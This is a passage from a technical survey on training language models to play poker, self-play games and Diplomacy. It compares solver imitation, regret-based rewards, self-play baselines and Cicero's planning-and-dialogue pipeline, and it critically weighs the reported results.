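*Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization* (Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, SmallThinker, on a solver's full distributions over moves in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Its method, SPOKE, penalises both the gap between the model's distribution and the solver's, and moves that the solver values below its average. SPOKE reduced exploitability from 0.326 to 0.213 in Kuhn, where ordinary imitation reached 0.276, and from 1.77 to 1.08 in Leduc.

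The Kuhn result is still worse than the 0.167 for a perfect copy of the top moves, but the training data covered only six of Kuhn's twelve information sets, so the model had to generalize to the other six. Polasa and colleagues did three training runs and did not test the parts of the method separately, so it is unclear how much the full distributions helped.

In the same experiment, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, raised exploitability in Kuhn to 0.758, far worse than random play. This may be because a preference pair marks the less frequent move as a mistake, even where equilibrium play includes it.

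Imitating experts can also make a model easier to exploit. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small models on about 32,000 games played by expert strategies, with written reasoning. The models became nearly deterministic and easier to exploit in every game tested. A second training stage reduced the reward by whatever a set of hostile opponents could win. Afterwards, those opponents gained nothing in Kuhn poker, although an opponent outside the set still might.

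A developer who copies this penalty must compute it separately for each practice game. The training method compares each game's reward with the average of its group, so a penalty shared by the whole group cancels out.

### Accuracy on positions and strength in play

Zhuang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 110,000 of their positions. Its accuracy on the PokerBench test, counting both the move and the bet size, rose from 26.0 to 78.3 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for GPT-4. They then had three versions from the same training run play two-player matches of 50,000 hands each:

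| Match, by accuracy on the test | Winner's margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| 78.3% against 66.0% | 24.8 |
| 78.3% against 58.6% | 50.9 |
| 66.0% against 58.6% | 35.0 |

With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95 per cent interval is about ±11 bb/100, so all three results are statistically significant. Within one training run, accuracy on positions predicted playing strength well.

It was a poor guide against a different kind of player. The best version lost to GPT-4 by 22.2 bb/100, but the match had only 1,000 hands, and the resulting interval of about ±81 is too wide to show which player is stronger. In the recorded hands, GPT-4 often made "donk" bets, which are bets into the player who raised before the flop. It made them in 15 of 60 opportunities and won all 15 hands. Solvers seldom make such bets, so the training data contained few replies to them. The trained model was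 also passive, betting or raising 0.31 times per round on the flop and turn, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.

Zhuang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how a player closer to equilibrium can lose to one further from it. With one point at stake in each round, a player who always chooses rock loses 1 point a round to a best response, while a player who chooses rock half the time and scissors half the time loses only half a point on average. Yet the second player loses an average of half a point a round to the first.

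One remedy is to add training positions that follow unusual bets, but the solver's labels for them may be unreliable. If the solver's opponent never makes a certain bet, CFR gives almost no weight to the regrets after it, so the solver's reply may be poor. To get better labels, a developer can solve the game again from just after the bet, with an assumed range of hands for the bettor.

SpinGPT's second stage, training on solver moves, also improved its play while slightly lowering its accuracy. The model exactly matched the professional's held-out decisions 79 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent. But it beat the earlier version by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands (±7.2) over 10,000 hands with duplicate deals and stacks of 25 big blinds. On the solver's positions, it chose the solver's move 78 per cent of the time, counting bets within half a big blind as correct.

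### Eight card games and the effect on general ability

Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* They trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight games. They used a million examples each for Japanese mahjong and the Chinese games DouDizhu and Guandan, and 400,000 each for Uno, gin rummy, Leduc, limit hold'em and no-limit hold'em. A combined training set had 3.1 million. The labels were moves without reasoning, mostly from strong game programs.

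In DouDizhu, where one landlord plays against two farmers, the models trained on the combined set won 85 to 88 per cent of their games against a rule-based program. Six larger models without this training, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, won at most 35 per cent.

The poker results are weaker evidence of skill. The teacher was a reinforcement-learning program not guaranteed to approach equilibrium, and the opponent moved at random. Wang, Bie and colleagues also kept only the winner's moves. In two-player poker, a player who folds loses the hand, so the data should contain no folds.

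Keeping only winning moves also distorts mixed strategies. Suppose that in the 60/40 position, betting wins the pot 70 per cent of the time and checking wins it 50 per cent. The two moves can still be worth the same, because a failed bet loses more chips. But for every 100 hands, the filter keeps 42 bets and 20 checks, so the model learns to bet 68 per cent of the time instead of 60.

In DouDizhu, a 14-billion-parameter model won 86 per cent of its games as landlord but only 57 per cent as a farmer. Wang, Bie and colleagues suspect that the filter also harmed teamwork between the farmers, because when they win, it keeps the moves of both, even if one played badly.

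Training on games reduced the models' scores in general knowledge, mathematics and coding. A further round of training on 60,000 general examples and 8,000 game examples partly restored these scores. Most game scores did not fall much, but Llama's mahjong score dropped from 1.38 to 1.08, on a scale where 3 means always finishing first. A developer who needs the model to negotiate or explain its moves as well as play should therefore include general examples in the training data and test those abilities separately.

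### Rewards from a solver's regrets

Before they built ToolPoker, Dai and colleagues tried to train Qwen2.5-7B to play without tools. It first imitated the examples later used for ToolPoker, without the solver queries. CFR+ had chosen the moves in these examples, and GPT-5-mini had written the reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward for each move *a*:

$$R(a) = \frac{r(a) - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

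Here *r*(*a*) is the move's cumulative regret from a CFR solver run beforehand, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the moves available at that point. If three moves have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their rewards are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30. This reward gives the model a signal at every decision, whereas the result of a hand comes only at the end and depends heavily on the cards.

This reward has the same weakness as a single-move label. Regret matching would play the three moves with probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0, but a model earns the highest average reward by always choosing the first move. Training includes a penalty for differing too much from the starting model, which may preserve some mixing.

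Dai and colleagues compared this method with one that started with the same imitation stage but then had the model play against copies of itself, with a reward based only on the result of each hand. The table gives chips won or lost over 100 games. The averages cover the seven opponents that all four versions faced.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn, average | Kuhn, against CFR+ | Leduc, average | Leduc, against CFR+ |
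|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.9 | −36.0 | −47.9 | −68.5 |
| Regret reward only | +3.6 | −5.0 | −28.7 | −55.0 |
| Imitation, then game-outcome reward | +9.0 | −14.0 | −80.5 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | +15.7 | −2.0 | −15.3 | −34.0 |

In Kuhn, every form of training helped. In Leduc, training on the game-outcome reward made the model worse, while training on the regret reward improved it, though it still lost to CFR+. If a 100-game Leduc match has a standard deviation of 40 chips, as estimated earlier, the two trained models differ by about three standard errors. Each differs from the untrained model by only about one and a half, though the direction of each difference was the same against all seven opponents.

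The two models also differed in more than their reward, since the regret-trained model practised against a random player and the other against itself. Dai and colleagues write that the regret reward does not help in Leduc without the imitation stage. They cite a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini, but in their results table that figure is for the game-outcome method. With the regret reward alone, the model won 2.5 chips from the same opponent.

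The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to how well they played. In Leduc, the model trained on game outcomes played the worst of the four, but its reasoning scored 1.89 out of 2 for use of poker theory, close to the regret-trained model's 1.93. The reasoning also still contained factual errors. In one hand, the regret-trained model claimed that CFR would call when calling was not a legal move.

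### What carries over to other stacks, rules and games

SpinGPT trained on games that started with 25 big blinds per player, but its match against Slumbot was played with 200. At first, the version trained only on Maugin's decisions lost heavily because it went all-in far too often. Going all-in is often correct with a short stack but disastrous with a deep one. Maugin and Cazenave then added code that replaced each all-in with a bet of two thirds of the pot or a raise to three times the opponent's bet.

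With this patch, the model beat Slumbot by 13.4 bb/100 over 30,000 hands, with a 95 per cent interval of ±12.9, so its true advantage could be close to zero. Maugin and Cazenave also chose the patch after seeing the model lose. The version trained on solver moves has not played Slumbot. They list a similar result for *PokerGPT*, 15.8 ± 4.9 over 10,000 hands, but if luck affected each hand as much as in SpinGPT's match, the margin would be about ±22.

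Training on one form of poker helps with the others, at least against a random player. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B in tests by Wang, Bie and colleagues, in the units of the test software:

| Trained on | Leduc | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Leduc | 1.24 | 2.56 | 7.58 |
| Limit hold'em | 1.18 | 2.84 | 4.83 |
| No-limit hold'em | 1.01 | 2.12 | 7.75 |
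| Japanese mahjong | 0.64 | 0.91 | −0.87 |

A model trained on Leduc, which has six cards and fixed bets, did almost as well in no-limit hold'em as one trained on hold'em itself. It may have learned to keep betting and rarely fold, which works against an opponent who folds at random, since it is unlikely to have learned deep-stack strategy from Leduc. Training on Guandan also raised the win rate in DouDizhu, which has similar rules, from 9 to 29 per cent, but training on DouDizhu barely helped in Guandan.

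Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more strictly in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, using random payoff tables for two players who move at the same time. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out equilibrium probabilities for tables with two or three moves per player, then tested it on larger ones. An answer counted as a success if the players could gain, on average, less than 10 per cent of the payoff range by switching strategies. The table gives the success rate for the first answer.

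| Method | 3 moves each | 5 moves each | 7 moves each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solver probabilities | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained with a reward for low exploitability | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| No model: always pick the move with the best worst case | 74% | 28% | 10% |

The untrained model never succeeded on its first answer with five or seven moves, so some of the training carried over. But on the larger tables, the trained model did little better than a one-line rule that never mixes. Nie and colleagues also report 61 per cent success with five moves, but that figure counts the best of four answers, chosen by computing the exploitability of each. An agent could do the same only if its harness had the payoffs, and then the harness could solve the game directly.

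The model solved almost no games in which each player had twelve moves. Prompt length does not explain this, because the model still solved 95 per cent of three-move games when Nie and colleagues padded them to twelve moves with options no sensible player would choose.

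## Training by self-play

In self-play, a model plays against itself and learns from the results. Unlike fine-tuning on a solver's moves, this doesn't require a solver, only a program that runs the game and scores it. Researchers have trained language models this way to make them play better and to improve their reasoning in mathematics and other subjects. Papers often report both results together, but the two claims need different evidence.

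### The training loop

1. The harness starts a batch of games in which the same model plays both seats. The prompt tells the model which seat it has.
2. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning and a move. The harness extracts the move and updates the game.
3. At the end of the game, each seat gets a return, usually 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The training program makes replies from better-than-expected games more likely and replies from worse-than-expected games less likely.
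5. The updated model plays the next batch.

Step 4 is a policy-gradient update. It moves the model's weights in this direction, averaged over the batch:

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} (R_p - b_p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t, p)$$

Here *p* is a seat, *T<sub>p</sub>* is the set of its turns, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the text the model sees at turn *t*, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is its reply, including the reasoning. π is the probability the model gives to that reply, and *R<sub>p</sub>* is the seat's return. The baseline *b<sub>p</sub>* estimates the seat's usual return. The advantage is *R<sub>p</sub>* − *b<sub>p</sub>*, and a positive advantage makes the reply more likely.

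Every reply in a game gets the same credit under this rule. If a player in Kuhn poker bluffs with the Jack and the opponent calls, the update makes the bluff less likely, even if the bluff was sound. Only the average over many hands shows whether bluffing is profitable. This may be one reason outcome rewards made Dai and colleagues' model worse at Leduc poker.

### SPIRAL and its baseline for each seat

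*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading negotiation. Each run had 400 updates of 128 samples. For the smallest model, a run took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors.

SPIRAL subtracts a baseline from each player's return. It keeps a separate baseline for each seat in each game, because one seat may be easier to win from. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60 per cent of games, draws 10 per cent and loses 30 per cent, for an average return of 0.3. The average return over both seats is always zero, so a shared baseline would have no effect. A win would count as +1 and a loss as −1 for either seat, and training would make most first-player replies more likely just because that seat wins more often. With a baseline of 0.3, a first-player win counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3, and the first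 player's adjusted returns average zero. After each game, SPIRAL updates the baseline to 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the new return.

In theory, a baseline affects only the noise in the updates, not their average. But the noise did great damage when Liu and colleagues trained on the raw returns with no baseline. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 updates, until the model output only a move. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent. With separate baselines, its replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

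### Credit for each turn in MARSHAL

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a baseline for each seat, but credits each turn only with the rewards received on that turn or later. This matters in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team scores a point for each card it plays correctly. If it scores on turns 2 and 5, the first two turns get credit for two points, turns 3 to 5 for one, and later turns for none.

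Yuan and colleagues used their method, MARSHAL, to train Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. On a scale where 100 is the theoretical optimum, the model scored 54.3 in the small Hanabi, compared with 24.9 for a model trained on the same games with SPIRAL's method. The two models were about equal in Kuhn poker, which pays out only at the end. In Leduc poker, which neither model had trained on, the MARSHAL model scored 54.6 and the SPIRAL model 6.1. Turn-by-turn credit cannot easily explain that gap, since Leduc also pays out only at the end.

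### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

A developer could instead train the model against a strong opponent that never changes. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as the opponent. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5 per cent by update 384, but it improved less on other tests than the self-play model did. They conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini. The self-play model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier. They take this as a sign that the challenge rose steadily, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against an earlier version.

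Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained against a search program did better in tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, although that program was one of the two test opponents. The search-trained model did worse in Connect Four, scoring 20.4 when moving first, compared with 30.7 for the self-play model. A model trained on Kuhn poker against an exact equilibrium player scored slightly worse in Kuhn poker than the self-play model and zero in every other game.

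An equilibrium player is also a poor teacher of mixed strategies, because it does not punish bluffing at the wrong rate.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, the opponent changes with the model, so a strategy that wins now may lose later. Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem in a few updates. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of move *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* its average payoff against the current strategy, with one point at stake. A simple update is

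$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{2u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{2u_j}}$$

Suppose the player starts with 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Against this mix, paper wins 50 per cent of the time and loses 20 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.3 points on average. Rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The update therefore shifts play towards paper, which then gives scissors a positive average score.

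| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Points a best response wins per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 12% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15% | 71% | 14% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4% | 61% | 35% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2% | 23% | 76% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 19% | 1% | 81% | 0.80 |
| 7 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0.85 |

Each version beats the one before it, but version 2 beats version 8 by about half a point a round, and version 8 is far more exploitable than the starting strategy. A developer who compares only neighbouring versions would mistake this cycle for steady progress. Smaller updates slow the cycle but do not end it. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that plain gradient self-play orbits the equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games without reaching it. Bluffing and calling rates in Kuhn poker cycled in the same way under CFR, each shifting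 in response to the other.

### Averages, pools and reference policies

One remedy is to use the average of past strategies, as CFR does. The nine strategies in the table average 32 per cent rock, 27 per cent paper and 42 per cent scissors, and a best response wins only 0.15 points a round against that mixture. With a neural network, a developer can average the strategies by saving old versions and drawing one at random for each game. Averaging the network's weights does not have the same effect. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) describes fictitious self-play as also training against every earlier strategy with equal weight.

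Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) weight the saved policies more carefully. In the version Li and colleagues describe in their work on discovering algorithms, each round trains a best response to a mixture of those policies, such as an equilibrium, and adds the response to the pool.

If the pool starts with rock, the best response is paper. With only rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next policy added is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can gain against that mixture. The drawback is that each new policy needs its own training run.

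The third remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL measures how far the current policy π has moved from the reference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A fixed reference stops the cycling but biases the result. If the reference moves at random, for example, it pulls the player towards calling with the Queen in Kuhn poker half the time, although the equilibrium rate is one third. DeepNash, the Stratego program, avoids this bias by periodically replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy.

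If the reference gets too old, it can pull the policy back to an outdated strategy. Savcı compared a copy replaced every 200 updates with a running average. Both lagged by about 100 updates on average, but the copy's lag rose to 200 before each replacement, while the running average's lag stayed at about 100. Training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the copy and in none with the running average. Replacing the copy every 100 updates removed most of the difference. Savcı tested these methods on small networks, not on language models.

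Self-play training of language models uses few of these remedies. SPIRAL and MARSHAL train the model only against its current version. SPIRAL sets the reference penalty to zero, while MARSHAL sets λ to 0.2 but does not test whether this prevents cycling. PSRO is more common when an LLM writes policies as code. Hennes and colleagues use it this way, as does *COvolve* (2026), in which the LLM also writes the environments.

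Small specialised networks have made more use of pools. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained against a pool of its best past versions in Kuhn and Leduc. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used a league of trained agents to beat two open LLMs at a card game with hidden hands. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. A developer choosing a final model from a pool must therefore decide whether to favour an agent that beats weak players by a large margin or one that beats everyone narrowly.

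### When every game ends the same way

Self-play can also stall because the games stop providing information. If nearly every game ends in a draw, the baseline settles near zero and so does the advantage, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, detect this with match entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{o} p_o \log p_o$$

The sum runs over wins, draws and losses, and *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of games with outcome *o*. *H* is 1 when the three outcomes are equally common and about 0.10 when 98 per cent of games are draws, 1 per cent are wins and 1 per cent are losses.

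The DEPT method keeps one baseline that follows recent results and another that changes slowly. When the two agree and entropy is low, it raises the baseline for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so rare wins count for more. This helps a model that is stuck repeating the same play, but it also changes the training objective, because the baseline now depends on the result. Good play should also produce low entropy in tic-tac-toe, where two sound players always draw.

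*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies more games for self-play. One LLM role designs a game and another writes its code inside a template. The template's fixed code assigns rewards and controls what each player sees, so a generated game cannot leak hidden cards. A model from a different family then writes the same game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two programs disagree on any outcome. GameSmith started with SPIRAL's three games and added 26, for a total of 336 variants.

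With so many variants, a separate running baseline for each is unreliable, because the model plays each one only a few times. GameSmith's baseline combines results from the current batch with a prediction from the game's features:

$$b = \frac{K\bar{R} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

*R̄* is the average return in *K* other plays of the same game from the same seat, *m* is the prediction, and κ is its weight. With *K* = κ = 4, an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. At each turn, the program also subtracts an estimate of how good the position already was.

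The share of draws on SPIRAL's games rose during training from about 10 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent, depending on the model, but it never passed about 15 per cent on GameSmith's games.

### Learning from a search program's self-play

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) use a separate program to play the games, rather than the language model. They trained a search-based program on each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. At each position, it ran 50 simulations and recorded its chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. Code replayed these moves to check them and converted them into text.

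Direct imitation of this text worked less well than on-policy self-distillation, in which the model receives only the position and writes its own reply. A frozen copy of the model, given both the position and the search record, then assigns a probability to each next word of that reply. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model gets guidance on its own reasoning, including its mistakes.

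In all four games, both players can see the whole board. Using the method for poker would require a different teacher, because a search that treats hidden cards as visible would teach the model strategy fusion, the error in the coin game.

### Evidence for better play

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base | Wins against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games | 18.7% | 59.5% |
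| MARSHAL, Qwen3-8B | Score against a near-equilibrium program in Leduc (optimum 100) | 7.3 | 53.9 |
| DEPT, Qwen3-4B-Base | Wins in a trading game against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models | 1.0% | 32.4% |
| GameSmith, Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play stage only | Best-of-three series won against Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 54 unseen variants | 39.7% | 42.5% |
| Search distillation, Qwen3-4B-Base | Wins in 15 unseen board games | 15% | 45% |

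The starting point explains much of SPIRAL's gain. Qwen3-4B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, won 0.2 per cent of its games of Pig Dice, a simple game. The instruction-tuned version won 97.6 per cent without any game training, and 57.6 per cent over all six games. On the three games SPIRAL trained on, the instruction-tuned model did slightly better than the SPIRAL-trained model, averaging 49.1 per cent against 47.1.

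MARSHAL gives better evidence of skill in games with hidden information. Its starting model could already follow instructions, and the trained model played 1,000 games against each near-equilibrium opponent, including at Leduc poker, which it had not trained on. But these opponents gain only when the model chooses an action with a lower expected value against them, so it may still bluff far too much or too little.

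In the same trading game, DEPT won 32.4 per cent of its games and lost or drew the rest, while SPIRAL's method won 16.8 per cent. GameSmith's self-play stage added 2.8 percentage points over about 700 series, roughly one standard error of the difference. The model still lost more series than it won against an ordinary model of the same size.

The search-distillation result is less certain than it looks. The model won 45 per cent of its games, while a control that learned from a simple rule-based player, without search, won 35 per cent. The model's reported win rates are all multiples of five, as they would be with only 20 games per test. In that case, search would have added only two wins. Molfetta and colleagues also report an average score of 39.9 per cent, counting draws as half a win. This score cannot be lower than the win rate over the same games, so the two figures must use different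 samples or averages.

The main results in all five studies are win rates or average returns, not exploitability. Measuring exploitability in Kuhn poker would take 4,800 replies from the model, fewer than many of these tests take. A developer can ask the model for its move 400 times at each of the twelve information sets, which estimates each move's probability to within about 5 percentage points, and then compute the best response to those frequencies.

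### Evidence for transfer to reasoning

SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, without training on such problems. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its score to only 39.7, so self-play added something that expert examples did not. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4. Wang and colleagues reran SPIRAL's method on more conversational games and found a smaller gain on the same tests, from 31.1 to 34.7.

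Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn habits from games, such as case analysis and expected-value calculation. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These results fit their explanation, but the habits might also have grown under other kinds of training.

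Another possible explanation is that training teaches a base model to answer test questions in the expected form. Four of the studies report scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems:

| Study | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| DEPT | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| GameSmith, imitation stage | 63.2% | 79.4% |
| Search distillation | 56.4% | 74.0% |

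The untrained scores for the same model differ by 17 points, while the trained scores differ by about 5. Differences in prompts and scoring therefore seem to account for part of the reported gains.

Gains are also much smaller for models that already reason well. SPIRAL raised a distilled DeepSeek model from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent, and search distillation left Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled at about 75 per cent in mathematics. Search distillation also left Llama 3.1 8B slightly below its starting score of 19.5. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 12.5 points, but the rule-based control raised the same model by 9.8, so most of the gain did not depend on search.

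GameSmith has the most informative controls. Before self-play, its models imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself. The table gives average scores on 13 tests. The three imitation columns show results from training with the same teacher and the same amount of text.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation: ordinary reasoning problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
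|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. Ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well as games for that model and much better than games for Mistral. Removing the teacher's reasoning and keeping only its moves lowered the score to 28.8, so the written reasoning matters more than the game results. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The scores come from selected checkpoints, so the smallest gains could reflect the choice of checkpoint.

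MARSHAL raised Qwen3-4B from 60.7 to 62.8 per cent when the model worked alone, but the SPIRAL model it was compared with scored 63.8. The gains were larger when several copies of the model debated (3.5 points) or worked together (3.0 points). The paper highlights a 10-point gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, but this is three more correct answers on a 30-question test.

Some evidence suggests that self-play in games improves reasoning in small base models, but these gains are weak evidence of better play. GameSmith's self-play stage improved its reasoning scores but barely changed its results in unseen games.

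### Signs that a run is failing

In self-play, a model's reward can rise without the model getting better at the game. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a trading game with existing self-play methods, its reward and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. The model had learned to complete games with copies of itself but had not learned to beat other opponents.

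Loss of randomness is harder to spot because a strong player may also choose among fewer moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models in reasoning mode often lost variety in their moves while still far from optimal play, so skill could not explain the loss. Fine-tuning on several good moves per position partly restored the variety. Outside games, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that when a problem-solving model became nearly deterministic, it solved each problem either always or never, which left the model that wrote the problems with no signal to learn from. The paper suggests rewarding randomness or penalizing movement away from the base model.

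| Sign | What to record during training |
|---|---|
| One outcome dominates | Shares of wins, draws and losses for each game and seat |
| Moves lose their randomness | Move frequencies over repeated samples of the same position |
| Reasoning shrinks | Length of the replies, and a few full replies to read |
| The model beats only its own copies | Win rates against fixed opponents that play no part in training |
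| Strategies cycle | Results between all saved versions, not only neighbouring ones |

In SPIRAL, training on raw returns without a baseline destroyed the model's reasoning within 200 updates. On GameSmith's larger set of games, SPIRAL's baselines caused Qwen3-4B-Base to fall below its starting score by update 40, and the model recovered only near the end of the run. A developer who saves a version every 20 updates or so can go back to one from before the decline.

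## Diplomacy and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 wins. Otherwise the remaining players may agree to a draw, or the game stops at a set year. The game has no cards or dice, and all players see the same board, but they hide their plans and private conversations.

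Each turn of Diplomacy begins with private talks between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) lists the four possible orders: a unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit's hold or move, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the stronger side wins. A unit therefore cannot dislodge another without support, which often has to come from another player, and the rules do not enforce promises.

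### Why self-play alone falls short

In two-player zero-sum games, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a self-play program reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people. It had learned habits that did not fit what human allies expect.

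This happened even in the "no-press" form of the game, where players cannot send messages and communicate through their orders. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai et al., 2025) gives the example of Russia ordering support for an English move that cannot happen, which signals Russia's priorities to the others. Copies of one program can settle on any code that works among themselves. For instance, they might treat an undefended border as an offer of alliance, when a human neighbour would invade.

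### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used human games to avoid this problem. Its training data came from 125,261 games on the site webDiplomacy.net, including 12.9 million messages. During a turn, it works in four steps:

1. **Predict.** An imitation model reads the board and the conversation so far, and estimates what a human would do in each player's place.
2. **Plan.** A search adjusts these estimates for what each player stands to gain, then chooses Cicero's own orders.
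3. **Write.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits the orders planned for Cicero and the recipient.
4. **Filter.** Classifiers and other checks discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

Cicero revises its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the talks end.

The search algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player *i* chooses a mixture of orders π<sub>*i*</sub> that maximises

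$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the player's expected result. The second term is the reference penalty from self-play training, with strength λ and the imitation model's prediction τ<sub>*i*</sub> as the reference. In Cicero, the resulting bias towards human play is the aim. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best mixture gives each order *a* a probability proportional to

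$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

where *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the order's expected value. Suppose that England has just agreed to a truce. The imitation model gives an 80 per cent chance that England retreats and a 20 per cent chance that it attacks, but attacking is worth 0.05 more to England. With λ = 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack is 22 per cent. With λ = 0.05 it is 40 per cent, and with λ = 0.01 it is 97 per cent. The search therefore takes England's words into account but discounts them when England would gain by breaking them. It repeats the calculation for all players, because each player's best orders depend on the others'.

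In one test position, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted 85 per cent of the time that England would retreat, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England was hostile, Cicero predicted about 90 per cent of the time that England would attack, and it kept its defences in place. When England agreed but asked France to vacate two valuable provinces, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

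To learn to write messages that match a plan, Cicero's language model was trained on examples that pair each message with planned orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent. The orders that people eventually played were a poor guide to intent, since the sender might have lied or changed plans later. A separate model, trained only on turns where the players seemed truthful, therefore estimated what the sender and recipient would have done if the conversation had ended with that message. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged that 93 per cent of messages fitted Cicero's plan when the model was given intents, compared with 83 per cent for a model that knew the board but not the plan.

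In small expert-labelled tests, the filters caught 83 per cent of nonsense messages and 65 per cent of those that contradicted the intent. Another check estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocked messages that would hurt Cicero, such as a warning to the target of an attack. In Gemp and colleagues' solver-guided dialogue, a planner also steers a language model, but it chooses a tone, whereas Cicero's planner chooses the orders to discuss.

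### League results and the dispute over deception

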